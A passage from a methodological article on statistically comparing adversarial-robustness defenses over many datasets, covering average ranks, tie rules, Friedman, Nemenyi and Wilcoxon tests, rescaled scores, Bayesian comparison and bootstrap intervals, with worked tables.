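| Average C over the datasets it finished | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Remove datasets 3 and 4 for everyone | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| Give C the constant prediction's score | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
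| Rank C last | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Dropping the missing results favors slow methods, because they tend to time out on large datasets and are then judged only on small ones. A dummy score can be too low or too high. With it, C ranks third on dataset 3 but first on dataset 4, where 70% of the examples belong to one class and no attack can change a constant prediction. Dummy scores also affect mean accuracies. In Vos and Verwer's comparison, the eight methods' means over 24 cells ranged from 69.2% to 73.5%. A dummy score 20 points too low in one cell would lower a method's mean by 0.8 points, so five such scores would account for almost the whole range.

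Ranking unfinished methods last is reasonable if the claim is about what each method achieves within a stated time limit. If the claim is about robustness regardless of time, the missing results are unknown. A researcher can calculate the ranks twice, placing the unfinished method first in every missing cell and then last. C's average rank would be 1.00 when placed first and 2.00 when placed last, where it ties with A and B.

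Methods can also fail for reasons other than time-outs. Teymourian and colleagues could not run one rival on a larger image dataset because it needed too much memory, and they found that ELLE's penalty term often overflowed on wide networks at the strengths recommended in the ELLE paper. Before recording such a failure as a low score, researchers should try as hard to fix it as they would for their own method, and they should publish how many results are missing for each method.

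## How are results across datasets turned into average ranks?

Averaging a defense's robust accuracy over all cells can be misleading, because a point of accuracy matters more on some datasets than on others. If 75% of a dataset belongs to one class, a constant prediction already scores 75%, so a five-point gap is a fifth of the useful range. With two classes of equal size, the same gap is only a tenth of the range. Difficulty matters too, because defenses can't differ by much where the attack breaks almost every example or almost none. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, the usual reference for this step, argues that averages are meaningless if the results on different datasets are not comparable. Closely related problems are an exception, such as databases on one disease from several institutions.

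A single dataset with large gaps can also determine which method has the higher mean. In the SORA experiments, N-FGSM beat SORA by 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on TissueMNIST, but lost by 33.6 on PathMNIST. SORA's mean over the three datasets is 10.8 points higher, entirely because of PathMNIST.

Ranks avoid both problems by using only the order of the defenses in each cell. Between these two methods, N-FGSM has an average rank of 1.33 and SORA 1.67. However, N-FGSM's collapse on PathMNIST counts the same as any other loss to SORA.

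### Ranks and ties

The best defense in a cell gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. If *a*ⱼ is the robust accuracy of defense *j* in the cell, its rank is

$$r_j = 1 + \#\{l : a_l > a_j\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\#\{l \ne j : a_l = a_j\}.$$

The last term gives tied defenses the mean of the places they occupy, called the mid-rank. Two defenses tied for second occupy places 2 and 3, so each gets 2.5. With mid-ranks, the ranks of *k* defenses in a cell always add up to *k*(*k*+1)/2, and so do their average ranks over any set of cells. Checking this sum can quickly reveal mistakes in a published table.

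Researchers should rank defenses by unrounded accuracy, because rounding creates ties that the data don't contain. They also shouldn't treat two defenses as tied just because the difference on a dataset is not statistically significant. Demšar argues against the similar habit of counting only significant wins. If one algorithm beats another on each of 1,000 datasets, but never by a significant margin, luck could explain any one of the wins but is unlikely to explain all of them.

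### A worked table

Suppose we compare defenses A, B and C on four datasets, at a small and a large radius. Each entry is the robust accuracy in percent, with the rank in parentheses.

| Cell | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1, small radius | 72 (1) | 70 (2) | 65 (3) |
| Dataset 1, large radius | 51 (1) | 48 (3) | 50 (2) |
| Dataset 2, small radius | 88 (1) | 85 (2.5) | 85 (2.5) |
| Dataset 2, large radius | 64 (2) | 60 (3) | 66 (1) |
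| Dataset 3, small radius | 60 (1) | 58 (2) | 57 (3) |
| Dataset 3, large radius | 41 (2) | 43 (1) | 38 (3) |
| Dataset 4, small radius | 45 (3) | 75 (1) | 70 (2) |
| Dataset 4, large radius | 12 (3) | 52 (1) | 47 (2) |

The next step is to average each defense's ranks within each dataset, and then average the four results:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Dataset 2 | 1.50 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
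| Dataset 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |
| Dataset 4 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| **Average rank** | **1.75** | **1.94** | **2.31** |
| Mean robust accuracy | 54.1% | 61.4% | 59.8% |

The average ranks add up to 6, as they should for three defenses. A has the best average rank but the lowest mean accuracy, because it does very badly on dataset 4. Without that dataset, A would also have the highest mean accuracy, at 62.7%.

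### Threats first, then datasets

If dataset *i* has *T*ᵢ threats and there are *N* datasets, the average rank of defense *j* is

$$\bar R_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} r_{ijt}.$$

When every dataset has the same number of threats, as in the table, this equals the plain average over all cells. The two can differ when the number of threats varies. Suppose we test dataset 4 under six threats instead of two, and B, C and A finish in that order under all six. A plain average over the 12 cells would give A 2.17, B 1.63 and C 2.21, so B would now come first. Averaging within datasets first leaves the ranks at 1.75, 1.94 and 2.31. Dataset 4 should not count three times as much, because it is not three times as informative about new datasets. A plain average would also let researchers improve a defense's average rank by adding radii on the datasets where it does well.

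*What are the best systems?* (2022), a paper on comparing language-processing systems, describes the same choice for rankings on individual test examples. Its one-level method pools the rankings from all tasks. Its two-level method first combines the rankings within each task, then combines the resulting task rankings, so a task with more examples gets no extra weight.

Researchers should also average repeated runs within each dataset. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) did this for language models tested up to five times on each of 24 datasets.

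The combined average can hide differences between threats, so researchers should also report an average rank for each threat. In the worked table, the average ranks at the small radius are 1.50, 1.88 and 2.63, but at the large radius all three defenses average 2.00. A's lead therefore comes entirely from the small radius. The same applies to norms, because *Adversarial Frontiers* found that a high rank under one norm doesn't imply a high rank under the others.

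### The Friedman test

Some differences in average rank would appear even if all the defenses were equally good. Demšar recommends a procedure in two stages. The first is the Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks as a group differ by more than chance would explain. Unlike the usual analysis of variance, it doesn't assume that scores follow a normal distribution, which is hard to check with few datasets. Its statistic is

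$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\bar R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

If all the average ranks are equal, the bracket is zero. If the defenses have the same ranking on every dataset, with no ties, the statistic reaches its maximum, *N*(*k*−1).

Suppose five defenses have average ranks of 1.6, 1.9, 3.2, 3.9 and 4.4 on 10 datasets. The squares of these ranks add up to 50.98, so the Friedman statistic is 4 × (50.98 − 45) = 23.9, out of a possible 40. If the defenses performed equally well, the statistic would exceed 9.49 only about 5% of the time, so at least some of them differ.

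That threshold comes from a chi-squared distribution with *k*−1 degrees of freedom, which is an approximation. Because it makes the test too cautious, Demšar recommends a correction by Iman and Davenport:

$$F_F = \frac{(N-1)\,\chi^2_F}{N(k-1)-\chi^2_F}.$$

Here it gives 13.4, which is above the 5% threshold of about 2.6 for an F distribution with *k*−1 and (*k*−1)(*N*−1) degrees of freedom, so the conclusion is the same.

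The Friedman test expects one set of ranks per dataset. With several threats, researchers can run the test separately for each threat, or rank the defenses again within each dataset by their averages on that dataset, as the two-level method does. In the worked table, ranking again gives average ranks of 1.63, 2.00 and 2.38. The Friedman statistic is only 1.1 out of a possible 8, so these four datasets give no real evidence that A is better.

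### The critical difference

A significant Friedman test does not identify which defenses differ. For this second stage, Demšar describes the Nemenyi test, which calls two methods different if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

$$\mathrm{CD} = q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the gap between two average ranks when all the defenses are equally good. Every order of the defenses is then equally likely on each dataset, so a single rank has variance (*k*²−1)/12. Two defenses can't share a place, which gives their ranks a covariance of −(*k*+1)/12. The difference between the two ranks therefore has variance

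$$2\left(\frac{k^2-1}{12}+\frac{k+1}{12}\right)=\frac{k(k+1)}{6},$$

and averaging over *N* independent datasets divides this by *N*.

The factor *q* is the number of these standard deviations the gap must span. At the 5% level, it is 1.96 for two methods and 2.728 for five. It grows with the number of methods because a large gap is more likely to appear by chance when there are more pairs. For five defenses on 10 datasets, the critical difference is 2.728 × √(30/60) = 1.93, nearly half the largest possible gap of 4. On 40 datasets it is 0.96.

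| Number of defenses | 10 datasets | 20 datasets | 40 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 1.93 | 1.36 | 0.96 |
| 8 | 3.32 | 2.35 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 4.28 | 3.03 | 2.14 |

Halving the critical difference requires four times as many datasets. *N* must count datasets rather than cells, because results at different radii on one dataset are not independent.

If the only question is whether one new defense beats each of the others, Demšar advises against testing every pair. Five defenses form ten pairs, but only four include the new one. The Bonferroni-Dunn test corrects for just those four comparisons, which lowers *q* from 2.728 to 2.498 and the critical difference on 10 datasets from 1.93 to 1.77. Researchers have to choose this narrower question before seeing the results.

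Demšar also introduced the critical difference diagram, which places the methods along a line by average rank and joins those that the test cannot separate. For the five defenses above, here labeled A to E, the diagram would look like this with 10 datasets, and like this with 40 if the average ranks stayed the same:

```
average rank   1         2         3         4         5
               |---------|---------|---------|---------|
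defense              A  B            C      D    E

10 datasets          =================
                                     =============

40 datasets          ====            ========

======
```

With 10 datasets, one bar joins A, B and C, and another joins C, D and E. There is too little data to tell which group C belongs to. It can't belong to both, because A and B are significantly better than D and E. With 40 datasets, C is clearly worse than A and B, but the test still can't separate it from D.

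The Friedman test can detect a difference among methods when the Nemenyi test detects none between any pair. Demšar compared four versions of the decision-tree learner C4.5 on 14 datasets, with neither, one or both of two hyperparameters tuned by cross-validation inside the training data. The average ranks ranged from 1.96 with both tuned to 3.14 with neither. The Friedman test found a difference at the 5% level, but the largest gap between average ranks, 1.18, was below the critical difference of 1.25, so the Nemenyi test found none. One can conclude from these two tests only that some of the versions differ.

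### Testing pairs directly

The usual alternative to Nemenyi is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, applied to each pair of defenses. It has three steps:

1. On each dataset, subtract one defense's score from the other's.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs.
3. Add up the ranks of the datasets each defense won, and compare the smaller sum with a table of critical values.

In Demšar's comparison of C4.5 with and without tuning of one hyperparameter, the two sums were 93 and 12. With 14 datasets, the smaller sum must be 21 or less for significance at the 5% level, so the difference is significant when this pair is tested on its own. The Nemenyi test had not found the difference significant, with a gap in average rank of 1.14.

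The test uses more information than average ranks do because it gives more weight to large wins than to small ones. It therefore assumes that a larger difference on one dataset means more than a smaller difference on another, although it ignores how much larger it is. With several threats, researchers can first average the differences within each dataset, so that each dataset still contributes one value.

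Testing many pairs makes false positives likely, so researchers adjust the thresholds with Holm's correction. For *m* pairs, they sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with α/*m*, the second with α/(*m*−1), and so on, where α is usually 0.05. They stop at the first p-value above its threshold and declare no further differences significant.

Five defenses form ten pairs, so the smallest p-value must be 0.005 or less for any difference to count as significant. A two-sided Wilcoxon test on *N* datasets gives its smallest possible p-value, 2/2ᴺ, when one defense wins on all of them. This is 0.0078 for eight datasets and 0.0039 for nine. With fewer than nine datasets, this procedure can't find any difference among five defenses, however large the gaps are.

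García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"*, advise against the Nemenyi test because it misses too many real differences. In their comparison of five classifiers on 30 datasets, the Nemenyi test found significant differences between four of the ten pairs. Holm's correction, applied to the same gaps in average rank, found five, and a more complicated procedure found eight. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, recommend the Wilcoxon test or a simple count of wins instead, partly because the Nemenyi result for two methods can depend on which other methods are in the comparison.

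Recent benchmarks often combine the Friedman test with Wilcoxon tests and Holm's correction. *Beyond IID* (2026) used all three to compare 27 methods for tabular data on 142 datasets, and found significant differences in 260 of the 351 pairs.

Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026) note in *MARS* that this approach has no single critical difference. Researchers still draw the diagram, but the bars mean something different. In *Robust Weight Imprinting* (2025), for example, positions show average ranks, and a bar joins two methods if the corrected Wilcoxon test finds no significant difference between them. Two methods close together can then lack a bar even though two farther apart have one, so the caption needs to name the test.

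### A published table and its ties

Vos and Verwer's comparison of robust decision trees shows how much the rule for ties can matter. They compared eight training methods on eight datasets, with three radii per dataset, and chose each tree's maximum depth by cross-validation on the training data. Two of the methods, TREANT and GROOT, build a tree one split at a time. The other six are versions of Vos and Verwer's own method, which gives the whole problem to a solver. The "warm" versions start the solver from GROOT's tree.

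| Method | Mean robust accuracy | Mean rank | Mean rank × 24 | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILP-warm | 73.5% | 1.583 | 38 | 17 |
| Binary-MILP-warm | 72.6% | 2.083 | 50 | 16 |
| LSU-MaxSAT | 72.9% | 2.125 | 51 | 13 |
| GROOT | 72.6% | 2.375 | 57 | 16 |
| RC2-MaxSAT | 72.4% | 2.667 | 64 | 10 |
| MILP | 72.0% | 2.917 | 70 | 12 |
| Binary-MILP | 71.4% | 3.958 | 95 | 10 |
| TREANT | 69.2% | 5.167 | 124 | 7 |

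The fourth column, which is not in the paper, shows each mean rank multiplied by the number of cells. All eight totals are whole numbers, apart from rounding. That would be a coincidence if ties were given mid-ranks, which often end in a half.

The sum of the mean ranks is stronger evidence. With mid-ranks, the mean ranks of eight methods must add up to 8 × 9/2 = 36, but these add up to only 22.9. The wins add up to 101 in 24 cells, so on average about four methods shared first place. Tied methods must therefore all have received the best rank of the places they occupied. If five methods tie for first, this rule gives each a rank of 1, while mid-ranks would give each a rank of 3.

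The table is inconsistent with a rule that gives two tied winners rank 1 and the next method rank 2 instead of 3, although that rule would also produce a low sum. Under that rule, a method with rank *r* has at least *r*−1 different scores above it, so at most 9−*r* methods can share first place in that cell. TREANT's ranks add up to 124, so there could be at most 24 × 9 − 124 = 92 wins across the 24 cells. The table reports 101.

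Ties were common partly because several methods often made the same predictions. On the diabetes data, four of the eight methods scored exactly 64.9% at all three radii, about what a constant prediction would score. A warm version also ties with GROOT if the solver can't improve on GROOT's tree.

Giving tied methods the best rank makes all the methods look better. The average method has a mean rank of 2.9 instead of 4.5, so GROOT's 2.375 is much less impressive than it would be with mid-ranks. The rule also treats a shared win like an outright one, which can change the order of the methods. Suppose method P wins one cell outright and comes sixth in another, while Q comes fifth in the first and ties with four others for first in the second. Q has the better mean rank (3.0 against 3.5) when ties get the best rank, but P does (3.5 against 4.0) with mid-ranks.

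In the real table, Binary-MILP-warm is ahead of LSU-MaxSAT by a total of one place over 24 cells. It also has three more wins, many of them probably shared, so using mid-ranks could easily reverse the order. Mid-ranks can't reverse Binary-MILP-warm's lead over TREANT. A mid-rank among eight methods is at most 3.5 places worse than the best rank in the tie, so Binary-MILP-warm's average rank would be 5.08 at worst, while TREANT's can't be better than 5.17.

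The usual tests, Friedman and Nemenyi, aren't valid for these ranks. The Friedman formula with eight datasets gives −116, but the statistic can't be negative. The Nemenyi critical difference for eight methods on eight datasets would be 3.71, which is larger than the 3.58 gap between the first and last methods. A valid test needs mid-ranks, which anyone can compute if researchers publish every method's score in every cell.

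## What do average ranks hide or distort?

Even with mid-ranks for ties, an average rank hides how large each win was, and it depends on which other defenses are in the table. Several researchers have proposed replacements, but some have the same weaknesses.

### Small wins and large losses

Rajabinasab and colleagues call the first problem magnitude-blindness. They illustrate it with three invented methods on 40 datasets:

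| Method | Datasets 1–20 | Datasets 21–40 | Average rank | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 94% | 1.5 | 94.5% |
| B | 50% | 95% | 1.5 | 72.5% |
| C | 30% | 30% | 3.0 | 30.0% |

Average ranks hide how much better one defense is than another. Suppose we rank two defenses, A and B. If A beats B by 45 points on half the datasets and B beats A by 1 point on the other half, they tie on average rank.

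In another of their examples, the average ranks put the methods in the wrong order for almost any practical purpose:

| Method | 30 easy datasets | 10 hard datasets | Average rank | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.0% | 94.0% | 2.5 | 94.8% |
| B | 95.1% | 40.0% | 2.0 | 81.3% |
| C | 95.2% | 35.0% | 1.5 | 80.2% |

C ranks first because it leads by a fraction of a point on the easy datasets. If these figures are robust accuracies, then on new datasets of the same kind, choosing C over A gains 0.2 points three times out of four and loses 59 points the fourth time. Attackers make this worse because they can choose their targets. If 40 organizations each protected one of these datasets with C, an attacker would look for the ten where it fails.

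Rank differences also mean less in the middle of a long table. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) points out that the gap between first and fifth place often reflects a real difference, but the gap between 21st and 25th usually doesn't.

Average ranks deliberately ignore the size of accuracy gaps, because a point of accuracy doesn't mean the same thing on every dataset. A large gap can also come from a flaw in the comparison. For example, much of N-FGSM's loss to SORA on PathMNIST came from untuned settings. A mean includes that whole gap, whereas a rank counts it as one loss. Many wins by 0.1 points are luck, but these even out over many datasets.

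These replies justify limiting the influence of a large gap, but not hiding it. A reader who sees a 45-point loss can check whether the radius, the settings or the defense caused it.

### How other defenses change the order

Suppose defense A beats defense B on six of ten datasets. Their average ranks are 1.4 and 1.6, so A is ahead. Now add defenses C and D, which score below both on those six datasets and between B and A on the other four:

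| Defense | Rank on six datasets | Rank on four datasets | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3.6 |

B is now ahead, although A still beats it on six of ten datasets. To see why, let *p*ₗⱼ be the share of datasets on which defense *l* beats defense *j*, counting a tie as half. The average rank of *j* is then

$$\bar R_j = 1 + \sum_{l \ne j} p_{lj}.$$

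A's average rank is 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 2.2, and B's is 1 + 0.6 + 0 + 0 = 1.6. Only one term in each sum comes from comparing A with B.

Switching from average ranks to average win rates doesn't help, because both put the defenses in the same order. With *k* defenses, a defense with average rank *R̄* has an average win rate of 1 − (*R̄* − 1)/(*k* − 1). *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for forecasting time series, includes this result and adds that Bradley–Terry scores, often called Elo ratings, also give the same order.

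Researchers can cause such shifts without meaning to. Benavoli and colleagues describe a paper that compares a new method and weaker versions of it with an existing method. The weaker versions beat the existing method whenever the new method does, and rank below both otherwise. If there are three weaker versions and the new and existing methods each win on half the datasets, the new method has an average rank of 1.5 and the existing one has 3.0. Papers on defenses often test versions of a method with one part removed, and those versions belong in a separate table.

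The order can also flip with real methods, as Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues found in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023). In published results of time-series classifiers on 108 datasets, replacing ResNet with STSF in the comparison moved DrCIF from behind InceptionTime to ahead of it. ResNet is a weaker relative of InceptionTime, and STSF of DrCIF.

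This dependence has some benefit. On the four datasets where A loses to B, it also loses to C and D, which suggests that it loses by a wide margin. The number of rivals ranked between two defenses is therefore a rough measure of the gap between them, and it partly makes up for the fact that ranks ignore the size of differences. But it is very rough, because it depends on which other defenses were included. An average rank is useful only if a defense is compared with a sensible group of rivals.

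### Effects on significance tests

The dependence also affects tests that compare average ranks with a critical difference, such as the Nemenyi test. In an example by Benavoli and colleagues, method A scores 50% and method B scores 80% on ten datasets, and the scores are reversed on ten more. When only these two methods are compared, they show no difference, with a p-value of 1. Adding three other methods changes the average ranks of A and B to 4.0 and 2.5. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the critical difference of about 1.4, so the difference between A and B is now significant.

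Adding methods can also hide a real difference. In a second example, B is truly better than A and wins on about 86% of datasets. With 20 datasets, a sign test, which only counts wins, detects the difference 94% of the time. Three much stronger methods are then added that almost always beat both A and B, so the gap between A's and B's average ranks stays the same. But the rank test assumes that average ranks vary more when there are more methods, which makes the threshold √5 times as large. B must now win on all 20 datasets for the test to detect the difference, which happens only 4.6% of the time.

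The researchers also compared naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, with a more elaborate version on 54 real datasets. They repeated the comparison ten times, each time adding a different pair from a set of five other classifiers. The difference between the two naive Bayes methods was significant in seven of the ten cases. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.0002 in every case, because it uses only the results of the two methods being compared. The researchers therefore recommend tests of this kind, with a correction for the number of pairs.

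Holm's correction makes the result depend partly on the other defenses again. Suppose a Wilcoxon test of A against B gives a p-value of 0.01. With three defenses there are three pairs, so the strictest threshold under Holm's correction is 0.017, and the difference is significant. With five defenses there are ten pairs, and the strictest threshold is 0.005. If no other pair has a smaller p-value, the difference between A and B is no longer significant.

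Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared four classifiers alongside every possible set of four others from a pool of 19. Across the 3,876 combinations, they found four different patterns of significant differences among the original four. They argue against correcting for multiple comparisons, partly because an accurate correction would have to include every variant that researchers tried and discarded.

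Without a correction, ten independent tests of equally good defenses have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Researchers can publish the uncorrected p-values, which don't change when someone adds a defense, and mark those that remain significant after correction.

### Pairwise tables and mean differences

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose replacing the critical difference diagram with a grid that compares every pair of methods. Each cell shows the mean difference in accuracy, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and the uncorrected p-value of a Wilcoxon test. They order the methods by mean accuracy, so adding or removing a method doesn't change the results or relative order of any other pair.

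The table below does this for the previous section's example of three defenses and four datasets. The accuracies at the two radii are first averaged within each dataset. A Wilcoxon test on four datasets cannot be significant at the 5% level, so the last column gives the largest loss instead of a p-value.

| First defense against second | Mean difference | Wins / ties / losses | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
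| A against B | −7.3 points | 2 / 1 / 1 | 35 points |
| A against C | −5.6 points | 3 / 0 / 1 | 30 points |
| B against C | +1.6 points | 3 / 0 / 1 | 3 points |

The table shows that A usually wins but has one very large loss to each rival.

One dataset can still determine the mean difference, as PathMNIST did for SORA and N-FGSM. The median difference between those two was 0.2 points in N-FGSM's favor. Ordering the grid by mean accuracy has the same problem. Reporting the median as well takes little space and shows when the mean depends on a few datasets.

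A grid also grows quickly as defenses are added, but a paper about one new defense can show just the row that compares that defense with the others.

Counting wins between pairs of defenses doesn't always produce a ranking. Suppose three defenses rank A, B, C on one dataset, B, C, A on a second and C, A, B on a third. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three datasets. Average ranks can't form a cycle like this, and here they give a three-way tie.

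### Rescaled scores and MARS

Another way to include size is to rescale the scores on each dataset so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. If *y* is a method's accuracy, and *y*_min and *y*_max are the lowest and highest accuracies on that dataset, the rescaled score is

$$s = \frac{y-y_{\min}}{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}.$$

MARS, the method of Rajabinasab and colleagues, keeps the ranks but multiplies each by a weight:

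$$w = \frac{y_{\max}-y_{\min}}{y-y_{\min}}.$$

The weight is 1/*s*, so it is 1 for the best method and grows as a method gets closer to the worst. The formula would divide by zero for the worst method, so MARS gives that method the largest weight of the other methods plus the biggest gap between neighboring weights, or a weight of 2 if all the other methods are tied. A method's final score is its rank times its weight, averaged over the datasets, and lower is better.

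In the first example with 40 datasets, B's weight on the first half is (95 − 30)/(50 − 30) = 3.25. Multiplying this by B's rank of 2 gives a score of 6.5. B scores 1 on the second half, so its average is 3.75. A averages 1.52, so MARS correctly puts A clearly ahead of B.

But both formulas use the best and worst methods in the comparison, so they also depend on which methods are included. The table shows what happens to A and B if only C changes.

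| C's accuracy on the two halves | Rescaled, A | Rescaled, B | MARS, A | MARS, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 0.99 | 0.65 | 1.52 | 3.75 |
| 30% and 93.9% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 11.50 | 3.75 |
| C left out | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

In the second row, C is still worse than both A and B on every dataset, but B overtakes A under both formulas. This is because C's score is now so close to A's on the second half of the datasets that A's 1-point loss to B covers most of the range of scores. With C left out, both formulas give the loser on each dataset the same score no matter how much it loses by, as ordinary ranks do. A and B each have an average rank of 1.5 in all three rows, so ordinary ranks are more stable here.

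Rescaling can also exaggerate trivial differences. On the easy datasets in the second example, only 0.2 points separate the best method from the worst, but rescaling stretches this gap to the full range from 0 to 1. C's average rescaled score is therefore 0.75 and A's is 0.25, which wrongly puts C ahead of A, as average ranks do. MARS puts A first, with 7.0 against 8.9 for B and 17.7 for C. But if 34 of the 40 datasets were easy instead of 30, B would come first, with 6.9 against 7.8 for A.

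On a fixed scale, a defense's score doesn't depend on the other defenses in the comparison. For each dataset, 0 could be the accuracy of a constant prediction and 1 could be 100%, or the matching bound where it is informative. If a constant prediction is 75% accurate and 1 is set at 100%, a defense with 85% robust accuracy scores 0.4. The scale still magnifies noise when the two reference accuracies are close, so it works best with radii that leave room for defenses to differ.

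### Bayesian comparison

A p-value doesn't give the probability that one method is better, and a high one doesn't show that two methods are equally good. Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and colleagues (2016) therefore recommend a Bayesian version of the signed-rank test in *Time for a Change*.

The analyst first chooses a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. The tutorial uses 1 point of accuracy in either direction. Let *z*ᵢ be the difference between two methods on dataset *i*, and let *r* be the limit of the region. The program gives the datasets random weights *w*ᵢ that add up to 1, and calculates the weighted share of pairs of datasets whose average difference is within the limit:

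$$\theta_{\text{equal}} = \sum_i\sum_j w_i w_j\,\mathbf{1}\left[\,\left|\tfrac{z_i+z_j}{2}\right| \le r\,\right].$$

It does the same for differences above and below the region, and finds which of the three shares is largest. This is repeated for 150,000 rounds with new weights, and an outcome's probability is the fraction of rounds in which it had the largest share. The calculation also includes one imaginary dataset with a difference of zero and about half the weight of a real one. Moving that difference to either extreme changed the probabilities only slightly.

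The table shows four comparisons on 54 datasets. AODE and hidden naive Bayes are refinements of naive Bayes, and J48 is a decision tree.

| First and second method | Wilcoxon p-value | First better | Equivalent | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes and AODE | below 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| J48 and grafted J48 | below 0.001 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| AODE and hidden naive Bayes | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
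| Naive Bayes and J48 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.77 |

The difference between the two versions of J48 is statistically significant but too small to matter. The last two pairs both have high p-values, but one pair is almost certainly equivalent, while the comparison for the other is inconclusive. This approach solves the problem of the pool because the results for a pair don't depend on which other methods are included.

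It only partly solves the problem of size. In the first example, it gives a probability above 0.99 that A is practically better than B, but the result would be the same if B's losses were 4 points instead of 45. In the second example, it gives a probability of about 0.76 that A and C are practically equivalent, although C scores 59 points lower on a quarter of the datasets. Treating them as equivalent would be a serious mistake in a security decision. The method finds the typical difference, which rare failures barely affect.

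The result also depends on the width of the region. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) says that no limits are uniquely correct and leaves the choice to the analyst's experience. The tutorial suggests 1 point for ordinary classification and notes that other fields may need a different value. A wider region may be sensible for defenses if the better defense takes ten times as much computation to train. Researchers should choose the limits before seeing test results, because a wide enough region makes any two defenses count as equivalent.

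### Why keep ranks, and what to put beside them

Ranks limit how much a developer can gain from a few datasets. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to bring a given language model to first place. It assumes the model would then get a perfect score on those datasets and its other scores would stay the same. The table shows the result for the median model.

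| Benchmark | Ordered by mean score | Ordered by mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 28% of subjects | 78% of subjects |
| BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 54% of tasks | 92% of tasks |

Without ties, mean win rate gives the same order as average rank, so the result applies to ranks too. The closest equivalent for defenses is heavy tuning on a few datasets. Average ranks limit the benefit of this tuning. With five defenses and ten datasets, going from last to first on one dataset improves a defense's average rank by only 0.4. Average ranks don't protect against someone adding weak variants of their own method to the table.

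Gordienko and colleagues also report that HELM, a set of benchmarks for language models, first used mean win rate because its tasks have different metrics. In 2025, its Capabilities leaderboard used mean scores instead, because win rates depend on which models are included and are sensitive to small changes in scores. Robust accuracy is always a percentage, so the original reason for ranks is weaker for defenses, but its useful range still differs between datasets.

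Average ranks are therefore worth keeping as one of several summaries. Researchers should fix the list of defenses before testing and give each defense a single entry. Alongside the average ranks, they should report the wins, ties and losses for each important pair, the mean and median differences in robust accuracy, and the largest loss and the dataset where it occurred. If the average ranks put two defenses in a different order from their direct comparison, as happened with A and B when C and D were added, researchers should point this out in the text.

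They should also publish the robust accuracy of every defense in every cell. Readers can then remove a defense they consider irrelevant, add a new one tested under the same conditions, and recalculate the ranks.

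## How certain is an average rank, and what does the interval cover?

Published results for every cell also let readers check how much the average ranks depend on the choice of datasets. A benchmark with other datasets of the same kind would have given somewhat different averages. Nobody can afford to run hundreds of such benchmarks, but the dataset bootstrap imitates them by drawing new collections from the datasets already tested:

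```
average each defense's ranks over the threats,
    separately for each of the N datasets

repeat 10,000 times:
    draw N datasets at random, with replacement
    take along the results of all defenses for each dataset drawn
    average each defense's ranks over the N draws
    record the averages and the differences between them

for each average and each difference:
    report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of its 10,000 values
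```

Some datasets appear several times in a new collection, and about a third don't appear at all. The program reuses existing ranks, so it needs no new training or attacks.

*TabReliBench* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare 16 models for tabular data on 160 classification datasets. It averaged each model's results over five random splits into training and test data, ranked the models within each dataset, and resampled the datasets 10,000 times. The best average rank for accuracy was 4.66, with a 95% interval from 4.07 to 5.28, or about 0.6 places in either direction. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of datasets, so with ten datasets and the same spread, the uncertainty would be about 2.4 places in either direction.

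### A worked example

Suppose we rank five defenses, A to E, on 12 datasets, and their order on each dataset is the same under every threat. A and B are similar methods that do well on half the datasets and badly on the other half. C, D and E take the remaining places.

| Datasets | Rank of A | Rank of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 to 11 | 4 | 5 |
| 12 | 5 | 4 |

In one resample, seven of the 12 draws might come from datasets 1 to 5, three from datasets 7 to 11, and one each from datasets 6 and 12. A then averages 2.17 and B averages 2.83. In another, the first group might supply four draws, dataset 6 two, the third group five and dataset 12 one, which gives 2.75 and 3.25. The full set of resamples gives these intervals:

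| | Original value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank of A | 2.67 | 1.83 to 3.50 |
| Average rank of B | 3.33 | 2.50 to 4.17 |
| B minus A | 0.67 | 0.17 to 1.00 |

### Intervals for differences

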